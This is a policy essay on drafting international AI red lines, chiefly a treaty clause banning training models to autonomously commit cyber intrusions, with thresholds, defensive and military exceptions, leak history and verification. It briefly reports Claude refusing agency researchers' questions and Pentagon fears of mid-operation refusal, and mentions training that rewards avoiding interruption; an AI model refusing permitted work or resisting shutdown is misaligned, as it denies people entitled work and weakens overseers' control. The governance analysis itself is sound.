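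Existing laws might give treaty negotiators some wording to start from. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined laws, official guidance and pending bills in nineteen countries and the European Union, none of which hosts a developer of the most advanced models. Of the 127 prohibitions they found, 90 concern a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Only one covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive hacking. No prohibition specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect.

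The prohibitions on capability are also weaker. Only a fifth of them are in binding law, compared with about half of the prohibitions on use. Ten of the 24 capability prohibitions come from the United Arab Emirates, which relies largely on advisory language.

Even when governments worry about the same danger, their rules have little in common. On loss of control, Emirati ethics documents say AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales limits self-replication and asks for a switch that can stop a system immediately. India wants human approval for critical actions, and the EU's code of practice forbids developers to proceed in certain circumstances. A negotiator could not combine these into a single threshold.

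Most of the prohibitions would also be hard to enforce. Schwab and colleagues found that 56 percent mention no way of detecting a breach. Among the rest, only 14 percent name a monitor other than the regulated party. Absolute bans, which most resemble red lines, do worse than conditional ones, because legislators tend to put them in criminal laws and ethics charters that nobody continuously monitors.

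A drawback of focusing on use, as Schwab and colleagues point out, is that a government can enforce a rule about use only after somebody has broken it, whereas it can test for a capability before a model's release. The countries in the study focus on use partly because they have no frontier developers to regulate, but do have companies and citizens who use the models. The study leaves out the United States and China, where a ban on training would matter most, so it provides little evidence of what those two governments would accept. It also leaves out military rules.

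### The case against drawing lines too early

Some red lines could do more harm than good. CeSIA, which co-runs the Global Call, says so itself in *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from November 2025. OpenAI was afraid to publish the weights of its language model GPT-2. CeSIA considers this caution reasonable given what people knew then, but thinks a ban on models at the level of the next version, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake. It warns campaigners against raising false alarms and suggests that they concentrate on severe international risks.

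Most of the harm in this example would have come from setting the red line at a level of general ability. A ban on models at GPT-3's level would have blocked translation, summaries and help with programming along with any misuse. A ban on models that can guide a novice through making a pathogen would have barely affected OpenAI at the time, because GPT-3 could not do that. The example is therefore a better argument against early limits on computing power or perplexity than against a narrow limit that a developer can test for.

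Even a narrow limit can be set too early. Negotiators who have never seen a capability may define it badly, and their mistake may then stay in the treaty for decades. If the feared danger does not appear, governments will also be less willing to believe the next warning.

CeSIA also argues for acting early. It expects neither a sharp jump between current models and superintelligence nor a large accident that would alert everyone, so people might pass the point of no return without noticing. Acting too early is also easier to correct than acting too late, because governments can lift an unnecessary ban after a few years but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. This favours drawing the line early where the possible harm is catastrophic, provided the agreement sets a date for reconsidering it.

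### Drafting a rule: who must obey, and what counts as an attack

The cyberattack red line that IDAIS proposed in Beijing is that no AI system should be "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses ..." Parties that agree on this danger still have much work to do before they have a rule. Developers may not be able to separate this ability from programming skill, so the rule could limit that skill too, but a drafter needs precise wording either way.

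AI systems cannot sign agreements, so the rule has to address their developers:

*No party shall train a model that can autonomously execute serious cyberattacks.*

This is now a rule about training, but whether damage is "serious" depends on the victim. The same attack might cost a hospital millions and a hobbyist nothing. A training team needs a definition it can apply to a model that has never carried out an attack.

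The Global Call's organisers suggest covering at least three kinds of cyberattack. The first is large-scale deception to obtain people's passwords, with AI help that a novice could use. This depends partly on persuasion. The second is finding and exploiting unknown flaws faster than defenders can repair them. That standard depends on the defenders' speed, so a model could cross the line because a software company cut its security staff and took longer to repair flaws. The third is a complete autonomous attack on well-defended infrastructure. This is the most useful example for a drafter because a developer can stage such an attack on a practice network and see whether the model succeeds.

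The article on the OECD's site recommends first marking what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then narrowing the gap between them case by case. Repairing a faulty program falls on the acceptable side, and taking over a company's network when given only the company's name falls on the unacceptable side. Harder cases include proving that a suspected flaw is real, guessing weak passwords during a security audit, and writing a program to exploit a flaw that is already public.

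A ban on unauthorised access would not forbid any of the attacks a model practises during training, because the developer owns every practice machine and consents to every attack on it. The owner's permission therefore can't decide these cases, although it usually separates a security audit from a crime.

The definition works better if it refers to the computer's defences. An intrusion could mean gaining access to a system, or control over it, by defeating a defence meant to prevent this. A model that logs in with a password supplied in its instructions has not committed an intrusion, but one that guesses the password has. Crashing a program to show that it has a flaw is not an intrusion either, unless the crash gives the model access.

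"Autonomously" also needs a definition. If any human involvement exempted a model, a developer could evade the rule by having someone press a key between steps. The rule should treat an intrusion as autonomous when the person does no more than name the target and let the model continue.

### Listing the forbidden acts

The next step is to tell the training team what it must not do. A narrow version might read:

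*No party shall train a model on hacking tasks.*

Developers could easily evade this rule, for instance by renaming the tasks. In ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face break-in, an agent succeeds by retrieving a hidden answer, so a company could call it a search exercise. The company could also train its model on thousands of written accounts of attacks, which are not tasks, or on the recorded attacks of another company's model. If the rule covered only the company's own staff, a contractor could do the work.

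A drafter who tried to close all these gaps at once might write:

*No party shall train a model on anything that improves its ability to attack computers.*

This rule would forbid training on ordinary programming material, because debugging exercises, operating-system manuals and courses on computer networks all make a model better at attacking computer systems. Every developer of programming assistants would be in breach on the first day, so enforcement would depend on whom the other parties chose to accuse.

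A workable rule has to name the acts separately and say what remains allowed.

| Act | Forbidden | Still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Collections of working attack programs and step-by-step accounts of intrusions | Programming manuals, descriptions of common mistakes, reports that a flaw exists |
| Setting practice tasks | Any task that rewards an intrusion, whatever its name | Repairing programs, making them crash, managing networks with supplied passwords |
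| Fine-tuning | Further training on records of intrusions, including for customers and on other developers' models | Further training on ordinary programming |
| Distillation | Training on the intrusions of a model that has the ability | Training on that model's answers about other subjects |

The rule on data follows Ben-Moshe's distinction between common programming mistakes and attack techniques. No filter catches everything, so a ban on training on any forbidden document would put all the parties in breach. They should instead promise to use a filter that meets an agreed standard. The standard should cover how much forbidden knowledge remains in the trained model, as well as how well the filter's classifier does in testing.

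A task can also reward intrusions without anyone intending it, as OpenAI's experience with its agents suggests. A developer that discovers such a task should have to withdraw it and restore a version of the model saved before the task had this effect. If the rule punished only deliberate training, companies would have a reason not to look for these tasks.

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is the hardest act to define. Companies use their best models to write exercises and grade answers for the next ones. Banning all outputs from a model that can hack would stop this work even in mathematics and medicine. Banning only records of the model's intrusions would disrupt less of this work, although the model's ordinary programming answers might still pass on some of its hacking skill. The narrower ban seems reasonable if the agreement also requires tests of the finished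 model.

### Setting a threshold

These rules would not stop an ability that emerges without targeted training, so the agreement also needs a limit on the result.

The parties could set the limit by testing models on practice networks that have the defences of an ordinary company. The rule would cover any competent programming assistant if the networks were too easy, and only models that are already extremely dangerous if they were too hard. The parties should count models that a developer supplies together as one system. Otherwise, a developer could train one model to find flaws, a second to exploit them and a third to move between machines, with each staying below the limit.

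They also have to decide how often a model may succeed. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 95 percent chance in sixty, so a ten-attempt test would miss it more often than not. An attacker who can retry easily may accept a much lower rate, since a model that succeeds in 1 percent of attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in a hundred. The parties might therefore treat a single success in sixty attempts as crossing the threshold, although a model with a 1 percent success rate would still record no successes slightly more than half the time.

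An outside tester should measure the ability, with the best tools available, before the developer uses the model beyond an isolated environment. The tester could also give the model a fixed amount of extra training before measuring. This would identify models that lack the ability but could acquire it in a few days, which matters especially for developers that publish their models' weights.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to go back to an earlier version or delete the model. If the developer could keep the model by adding safeguards, the agreement would become another if-then commitment.

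This part of the rule would restrict developers heavily, because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Astra would probably already be above any sensible threshold. If hacking ability improves with general skill, developers could not train more capable successors without breaking the rule, so a ban on hacking ability would limit nearly every other capability too. Drafters could instead set the threshold above today's best models, but the rule would then permit abilities that have already caused harm. They would also have to say what happens to the existing models. At a minimum, a party should not train these models further in intrusions or use their intrusions to train other models. The existing models' weights could still leak unless the party deleted them.

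### Defensive work and the review date

Defenders would need an exception to the ban, but an exception for all defensive purposes would be too broad, because a developer can describe almost any attack exercise as preparation for defence. The exception should instead cover specific activities. Parties could train models to find flaws, confirm that they are real by causing a harmless crash, repair them, and recognise attacks in progress, but not to use flaws to gain access to a system.

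Some defenders would consider this too strict, because a demonstrated break-in often persuades a company to repair a flaw. People could still use the model's findings to build that demonstration themselves. Testers would also need to let models attempt intrusions, which the rule can allow as long as the developer does not train on records of those attempts. Any exemption for armed forces would need a separate clause, so that a company could not obtain it by calling its work defensive.

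The review date addresses the GPT-2 objection. CeSIA wants treaty language that lets technical details change as the science advances. The parties could put the practice networks, lists of data and number of attempts in an annex that they update every six months. But CeSIA notes that companies can reinterpret vague thresholds to make room for their next model, and updating the annex might let them do this openly. A weaker threshold should therefore apply only to models whose training begins after the change.

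The ban should end on a fixed date unless the parties renew it. If renewal required every party's consent, one company could end the ban by refusing. If the ban instead continued until every party agreed to end it, one company could keep an outdated rule in force against its competitors. A majority vote avoids both problems, although parties with no advanced models could then outvote those that bear most of the burden.

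With these choices, the clause might read:

1. An intrusion is access to a computer system, or control over it, that a model gains by defeating a control meant to refuse it. It is autonomous if people only name the target and allow the model to continue.
2. No party shall train a model to commit intrusions, or pay or help others to do so. In particular, no party shall reward intrusions in practice tasks, fine-tune a model on records of them, or train a model on the intrusions of another model. Each party shall filter its training data to the standard in the annex.
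3. A party that learns that a task rewards intrusions shall withdraw the task and return to a version of the model from before the task had this effect.
4. A model crosses the threshold if, alone or with others that the party supplies, it completes an autonomous intrusion into a practice network listed in the annex in any of sixty attempts.
5. An independent tester shall test each model before the party uses it outside an isolated environment, and again after further training.
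6. If a model crosses the threshold, the party shall inform the others and, within thirty days, delete it or return to a version below the threshold. Additional safeguards do not remove this duty.
7. Parties may train models to find, demonstrate without gaining access, and repair flaws, and to detect attacks. They may test models for intrusions if they do not train on the results.
8. The parties shall review the annex every six months. This clause ends after three years unless a majority renews it.

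The numbers are only a starting point for negotiation.

### Applying the method to other dangers

The same steps produce a rule for biological and chemical weapons that is easier to comply with, because developers can filter out much of the specialist knowledge without reducing a model's general ability. Drafters also have existing treaties to build on. According to The Future Society, several participants in the Athens discussions preferred extending the weapons conventions to AI over negotiating a new and possibly weaker treaty. But the conventions define what states may not make or keep, so drafters would still have to decide which documents and questions go in the annex.

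For self-improvement, the main difficulty is setting the threshold. The research agenda compares how OpenAI and Anthropic defined this threshold in their policies at the time. OpenAI's definition required progress at about five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months, while Anthropic's required two years of average progress in one year. A company progressing at three times its former pace could have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Participants in Athens noted that developers already use AI to train and improve AI, so any limit will seem arbitrary to some people.

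A rule about shutdown has to work differently, because removing documents from the training data would not guarantee that people can stop the system. A clause could forbid tasks that reward a model for avoiding interruption, and require the developer to show that it can stop a model that is working towards a goal.

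## Which training, if any, to confine to military laboratories

The draft clause on intrusions makes no exception for armed forces. Some governments would refuse to sign it, because breaking into foreign computers is part of their intelligence agencies' work. They might accept a version in which companies give up the capability and a state that insists on having it may train it only in a closed government facility, for its own use.

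Today, a company usually trains the capability and sells the government access to the model. If this training were confined to military laboratories, the company would supply at most a general model without the capability. Government staff would add it, for example by fine-tuning the model on attack tasks, and would keep the resulting weights on isolated computers.

### Who has argued for confinement

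Nobody appears to have published a case for confining individual capabilities to the military. The closest proposals would put the most advanced AI as a whole under state direction. A commission advising Congress on China recommended such an effort in November 2024, modelled on the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs, according to CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) gives a security reason for government involvement, claiming that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory, though outsiders cannot check this.

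Critics of these plans object to secrecy and military control. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, contrasts the Manhattan Project, which had one purpose, with the civilian Apollo programme, whose guidance and propulsion technology also had military uses. The essay argues that AI is more like Apollo because a country needs to lead in many uses at once. This objection is weaker against confining only a few named capabilities to military laboratories, because companies would remain free to develop everything else.

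The Pentagon has not asked for training to be confined to military laboratories either. It wants companies to supply capable models and to stop restricting how the armed forces use them.

### The case for an exception

A government has to defend against capabilities that its enemies may have, even if its own companies have promised not to train them. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, 2024) want the United States and its partners to prepare for what the worst people might do with the most advanced models. The most direct way to learn what a hostile model could do is to train one. If every signatory gave up the capability, a country outside the agreement could surprise them with it.

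Military networks can also offer better protection than a company's. They can run without an internet connection, and staff need security clearances and risk prison if they take anything out. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's point that companies may need government help to prevent theft by states. But the government could help by guarding a company's data centre, so this need alone does not justify moving the training to a military laboratory.

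Thieves have fewer targets when fewer organizations hold a capability. In the earlier illustration, reducing the number of holders from five to one cut the risk by more than half for a capability that outsiders are slow to reproduce. That benefit disappears if many states claim the exception, since five state laboratories give thieves as many targets as five companies.

Supporters can also point out that armed forces must obey the law of armed conflict and that, in a democracy, the legislature controls their budget. This accountability is weaker when the work is secret. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers, says that American courts have mostly declined to let plaintiffs challenge the president's claimed power over foreign surveillance, and that the Pentagon can at any time change many of the rules that bind it.

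Outsiders already struggle to follow the Pentagon's Project Meridian, and they would find it harder still to follow what a classified laboratory was training. *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) describes the project, a study of future warfare that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced this autumn. Three watchdog groups are suing because they believe defence executives should not be shaping the Pentagon's priorities, as *Lawsuit says Pentagon's future warfare panel lacks transparency and balance* (Terrill, 2026) reports. Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities 'Have Been Entirely Opaque,' Judge Says* reports that the judge ordered the Pentagon to keep the project's records, including internal emails, because she did not want to rely on its promise to do so.

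### The case against an exception

A rival government cannot see inside a closed laboratory, so it may assume the worst and start its own programme. At a summit on military AI in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. Asia Financial reports that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the summit's pledge, and that the United States and China did not. The pledge was non-binding and mostly concerned human responsibility, testing and personnel training. Governments that would not sign it seem unlikely to let inspectors into a military AI laboratory.

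State programmes could also speed up the race. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that pooling American computing power in one organisation would, by itself, bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. A laboratory working on one capability would need less computing power, but a government that had built such a laboratory would have a reason to keep using it.

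Another objection is that an exception concentrates power. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take control of frontier AI because it threatens their monopoly on force. He considers the security risks real but warns that trusting governments blindly would leave the technology with intelligence agencies and political appointees, and he wants security measures that also distribute some of the power. *Falling AI costs and the proliferation of offensive* argues that a state must have the final say over a national AI project, so the power has to be spread within the state. For a hacking model, this could mean requiring a court or a second agency to approve each operation.

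Few governments could train a model with a forbidden capability without help from companies. OpenAI is keeping its cleared engineers and safety researchers involved in its work for the Pentagon, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. If company engineers helped a military laboratory train such a model, they would still know how to do it when they returned to civilian work, which is one of the leaks that confinement is meant to prevent.

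### How well states have kept dangerous things in

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools built by the National Security Agency. In April 2017, it released EternalBlue, which exploits a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many computers did not have it. In May, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and it disrupted at least a third of the hospital trusts in England. In June, NotPetya used the same tool, among others, to spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The American government estimated the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion. Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools.

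The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a group other researchers link to China was using versions of some NSA tools in March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them after observing an American attack. A state can therefore leak a capability by using it, however well it guards the laboratory. An AI model would be less exposed if it stayed on the state's own servers, because victims would see only its attacks, but they could still train their own model on records of those attacks.

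The CIA also lost hacking tools, and WikiLeaks began publishing files about them in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, over the theft. The agency's internal review found that staff shared administrator passwords and that there were no effective controls on removable drives. It estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The weights of a leading open model fill about one terabyte, which is within that range. The review said that if a foreign state had received the files and kept quiet, the CIA might still not have known of the loss.

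State laboratories have also leaked pathogens. In April 1979, a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In a 1994 article in *Science*, Matthew Meselson and colleagues mapped where the victims had been and showed that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the facility. At the time of the leak, the Soviet Union was running a secret biological weapons programme, although it had joined the treaty banning such weapons.

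The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill, are relevant to any exception for defensive work. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence institute. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. If the FBI is right, an insider took the spores from a laboratory whose purpose was defence.

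Even extreme secrecy has failed to prevent leaks. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how the Manhattan Project separated its working groups, put scientists' families in government housing and monitored their contact with the outside world. The physicist Klaus Fuchs still gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviets tested a close copy in 1949.

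None of this gives a leak rate, because outsiders can't count the secrets that states have kept. Nuclear arsenals are the best evidence in favour of military custody, since no state is known to have lost a complete, working weapon to thieves. But the theft of model weights is harder to notice than the theft of a warhead, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so the NSA and CIA losses are the closer comparison. Those losses are strong evidence against the claim that military custody prevents leaks, though they don't show that companies would do better.

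### The Chemical Weapons Convention's exception

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for everybody, including armed forces. Armies still need small amounts of nerve agent to test masks, detectors and antidotes, so the treaty allows them to make it for "protective purposes". The strictest limits apply to the chemicals listed in Schedule 1, which include sarin and mustard gas.

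| Rule for Schedule 1 chemicals | A possible equivalent for an AI capability |
|---|---|
| At most one tonne in the whole country at any time, for all permitted purposes | A ceiling on the chips that may run the model |
| One main production facility, with reaction vessels of at most 100 litres each | One declared training site with limited computing power |
| One further facility for protective purposes, making at most 10 kilograms a year | One further site for tests |
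| Only types and amounts that the permitted purpose justifies | A written reason for each dataset and training task |
| Yearly declarations, inspections and monitoring instruments at the main facility | Declared training runs, inspections and monitoring of the chips |
| Transfers only to another party, with 30 days' notice, and no passing on | No transfer to companies, and notice before any transfer to a state |

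The treaty also lets approved laboratories make small amounts for medicine and research, so its exception is not purely military.

The rule works largely because it limits how much chemical agent a state may keep. One tonne is plenty for testing equipment but far too little for a chemical war. The United States and Russia had declared stockpiles of about 28,000 and 40,000 tonnes. Inspectors can therefore learn something about a state's intentions by checking how much it has.

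A model can't be limited to a small quantity, because anyone with one copy can make more. The closest equivalent is a limit on the number of chips at the facility. If each copy needs eight chips and the facility may have 800, it can run 100 copies at once, which limits how many networks the state can attack at the same time. The limit would not constrain someone who stole the model and ran it on chips elsewhere.

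Inspecting declared facilities also reveals little about undeclared ones. In September 2017, inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denies it. Any party to the treaty can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. An AI agreement that copied these rules would be more useful to states that wanted to show restraint than against a state that wanted to cheat.

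### What governments do now

Governments mostly rely on models that companies train. The Pentagon has signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that a June 2026 executive order told an NSA-led group to design a process for companies to give the American government access to new models up to thirty days before release. The White House was still keeping the details secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

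A Semafor columnist thinks the real purpose is to give the government a head start in both hacking and defence (*The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*). This gives the state some of the advantage of confinement for a few weeks, but the company keeps the capability, so the number of holders does not fall.

AI laws generally leave the military out. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's AI convention, open for signature since 2024, excludes national defence. In the United States, no federal statute deals with autonomous weapons, according to Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Drafters who want an agreement to bind armed forces will therefore have to say so.

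### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It forbade their use for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Hegseth demanded that it permit "all lawful use". The Pentagon threatened either to force the company to comply under a wartime production law or to declare it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon had previously reserved that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

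Anthropic refused, and the same week OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement banned domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force (Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models*, 2026). According to the guest post on Astral Codex Ten, these promises probably add little to existing law, which is full of gaps, but the post's contributors are unnamed, so their legal expertise is hard to judge.

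In March, the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged both decisions. A federal court in California struck down one decision in August. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judge found it to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other decision by two votes to one, because the law behind it does not require a hostile motive.

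The appeal ruling matters for an agreement about training because the majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports. The majority reached this conclusion even though the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that the Pentagon feared deaths if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation.

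A company that promised never to train a military capability would also limit what the armed forces could do with its model, and the government might use the same reasoning to exclude it. The cases differ somewhat, because a model can unexpectedly refuse an operator in the middle of a mission, whereas both sides would know about a missing capability before signing the contract. An American company would still be wise to seek a written assurance that it will not lose government work by joining the agreement.

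Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

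Two days after the government's filing, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, complained on television that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Pentagon does not use Claude for "war activities", but also relays a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after talks had collapsed. Confining training to military laboratories would not fully resolve this dispute, because Anthropic's terms would still apply to a laboratory that built on Claude. To avoid them, the laboratory would need a base model from a more willing company, an open-weight model or one of its own.

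### Four questions for each capability

An exception for military laboratories makes most sense if the state has a defensive need, a weaker model would not meet it, and the laboratory can keep the capability from leaking. If rivals cannot tell defence from attack, the exception may also start a race. The table gives tentative answers for five capabilities.

| Capability | Is there a defensive need? | Would a weaker model meet it? | Can the facility hold it? | Can rivals tell defence from attack? |
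|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit development | Yes | Mostly | Doubtful | No |
| Pathogen design | Some | Mostly | Doubtful, with the worst consequences | No |
| Targeting for weapons | Yes | Often not | Not once it is in the field | Partly |
| Mass persuasion | Little | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Automated AI research | Disputed | Partly | Doubtful | No |

### Exploit development

Defenders need to find flaws before attackers do, and they work in hospitals, banks and software companies as well as in armies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) similarly argues that allies will need both access to such capabilities and independent control of them. The draft clause already allows companies to train a model that finds and repairs flaws without breaking in, which would meet most of this need.

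The main work left for the military is intrusion itself, for espionage, sabotage or realistic tests of its own networks. A laboratory that does this work has a reason to keep software flaws secret. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft's software, for more than five years. Microsoft could not repair the flaw during that time because it did not know about it. A military exception should therefore require the laboratory to report flaws to the software's maker by a fixed deadline.

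The history of encryption also suggests that the state would struggle to keep such a tool to itself if civilians wanted it. The American government once controlled encryption as a munition. *Restricting dangerous research* recounts how a free-speech lawsuit weakened those controls in the 1990s, and how officials reclassified most commercial encryption as a product with both civilian and military uses.

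Anyone who expects open models to match any military model within months will see little point in confining exploit development training to military laboratories, but those who think restraint by the leading companies would slow everyone else down may accept a military exception to get governments to sign.

### Pathogen design

A government might want a model that designs dangerous pathogens so that it can prepare vaccines against them. Weaker models could do much of this work, for example by predicting whether a mutation in a known virus would make an existing vaccine less effective. Better ventilation, masks and disease surveillance help against many pathogens and require no design model.

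Restricting access to sensitive biological data is an alternative to confining training to military laboratories. Jassi Pannu, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to such data but that nobody should post it anonymously online. The center (2025) has proposed a process for deciding which datasets need managed access, and wants federal oversight of risky research to cover work done on computers and work done in private companies. Civilian researchers could then study vaccines without relying on a secret military model.

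Limiting the number of holders would matter a great deal for pathogen design, because outsiders may need years to reproduce the capability. But it would be safer if no one trained it than if one state had it, and a leak could kill far more people than the Sverdlovsk release did. Rivals would also be suspicious of that state, because the Biological Weapons Convention permits protective work but, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, sets no tonnage limit and has no inspectors.

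These answers favour a ban without a military exception. Someone with good evidence that an enemy was already designing pathogens with AI might decide to allow one, particularly if defenders needed to know the likely design to make a vaccine in time.

### Targeting for weapons

Air defence is the clearest defensive need on the list. A battery must tell a missile from an airliner within seconds, and a less accurate model could get civilians killed. Companies would also lose little by leaving the final military training to the state, since the most useful radar and sensor data is usually classified.

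Confining training to military laboratories does less to prevent leaks of targeting software, because armies install it in missiles, drones and vehicles, and the enemy captures some of them. A thief would still need a weapon to use the software, which makes a leaked targeting model less dangerous than a leaked pathogen design. But that requirement offers little protection if the model recognises people and runs on a cheap drone.

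*The LLM Mirage* (2026) suggests testing models on automatic target recognition in satellite and aerial images, and checking whether dangerous capabilities emerge on ordinary hardware. If small teams can train good targeting models on ordinary computers, restraint by the largest AI companies will not keep the capability scarce. Companies also use similar image recognition in cars and rescue drones, so a rule confining training to military laboratories would have to apply specifically to training models to select targets for attack.

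Inspectors could in principle distinguish a model trained on incoming missiles from one trained on people and trucks, but the distinction is of limited use because a country with excellent air defences can attack others with less fear of retaliation. Targeting still has the best case of the five capabilities for a military exception. People who reject autonomous weapons altogether would disagree, because their concern is whether a human decides to fire, which a rule about where to train does not address.

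### Mass persuasion

A state needs to detect foreign propaganda campaigns and warn the public about them. It can train a detector on past campaigns without building a model that is exceptionally good at changing minds. Researchers might want such a model to test public defences, but they could learn a lot from ordinary models.

The main danger of a military persuasion model is that the state would use it on its own citizens, which requires no leak. Military secrecy makes such use harder to discover. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. Foreign governments would also be unable to tell whether a persuasion laboratory was preparing to counter propaganda or to spread it.

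The case for an exception is therefore weak. Persuading enemy soldiers to surrender can save lives on both sides, which is a serious reason to allow one. But armies already do this with leaflets and broadcasts, and a model good enough to persuade soldiers under fire would probably also persuade voters.

### Automated AI research

A government may fear that a rival with automated AI research will soon overtake it in everything else. Whether it needs a laboratory of its own for defence is a matter of judgement, since the laboratory would also help it overtake the rival. Officials could test existing models on research tasks to understand the danger. Barnett recommends that governments protect whistleblowers, track progress abroad, and require companies to report their capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware. He wants governments to be ready to restrain development before systems can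 automate AI research.

An exception for automated researchers would also undermine the other limits. A laboratory that had one could use it to work on hacking, persuasion or pathogen design, and so could anyone who stole it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes that a national project have a board to set red lines on how much authority AI systems get over research, and that oversight increase as the research speeds up. Such a board would make the laboratory safer to run, but rivals would still have to trust the laboratory's own account of what it was doing.

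Another option is to slow everyone down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose setting thresholds for dangerous levels of automation and giving companies that cross them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. They are not certain that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks, and they want to avoid rules that somebody could misuse to concentrate power, whereas confining training to military laboratories would concentrate power deliberately.

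Reasonable people disagree about whether to exempt military laboratories mostly because they make different assumptions about the rival country. If the rival would stop too, an exemption would lose the main benefit of the agreement. But if the rival is secretly close to success, a country that gives up the research could end up at its mercy, and continuing in a guarded state laboratory may seem less dangerous than stopping.

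### Drafting the exception

If the parties allow an exception for any capability, they could adapt the chemical treaty's rules:

1. A party may train a capability listed in the annex only for a protective purpose, and only at one facility that it has declared to the other parties at least 180 days in advance.
2. Each year, the party shall declare the facility's computing power, the kinds of data and tasks it uses, and the purpose of each training run. Computing power shall stay below the limit in the annex.
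3. The party shall admit inspectors to the facility.
4. The party shall not give the trained weights, or records of the model's forbidden outputs, to any company. It may install the weights only in types of equipment that it has declared.
5. Company staff who work at the facility shall not train models for a company for two years afterwards.
6. The party shall report any software flaw that the model finds to the software's maker within 90 days.
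7. The exception ends with the ban it belongs to, unless the parties end it sooner.

The third rule will probably be the hardest to negotiate, because the facility would hold military secrets unrelated to the agreement. If a state refuses the rule, its rivals would have to accept an exception on trust.

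## Checking that something was not trained

To confirm that a developer never trained a capability, an inspector would have to account for everything the developer did with its chips over months or years, including chips it rented from others. The model's weights are of little help because they contain no record of the data and tasks that produced them. A deployment restriction is easier to check because it concerns who may use a model and for what. An inspector can check much of it from outside the company by opening an account, asking forbidden questions and looking for users who should not have access.

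Testing the model does not establish whether it was trained to hack either, because hacking ability can come with general programming skill. The draft clause on intrusions includes a promise not to train on certain tasks and a promise to stay below a threshold. Inspectors can check the first only from records and witnesses, but testers can check the second by examining the model.

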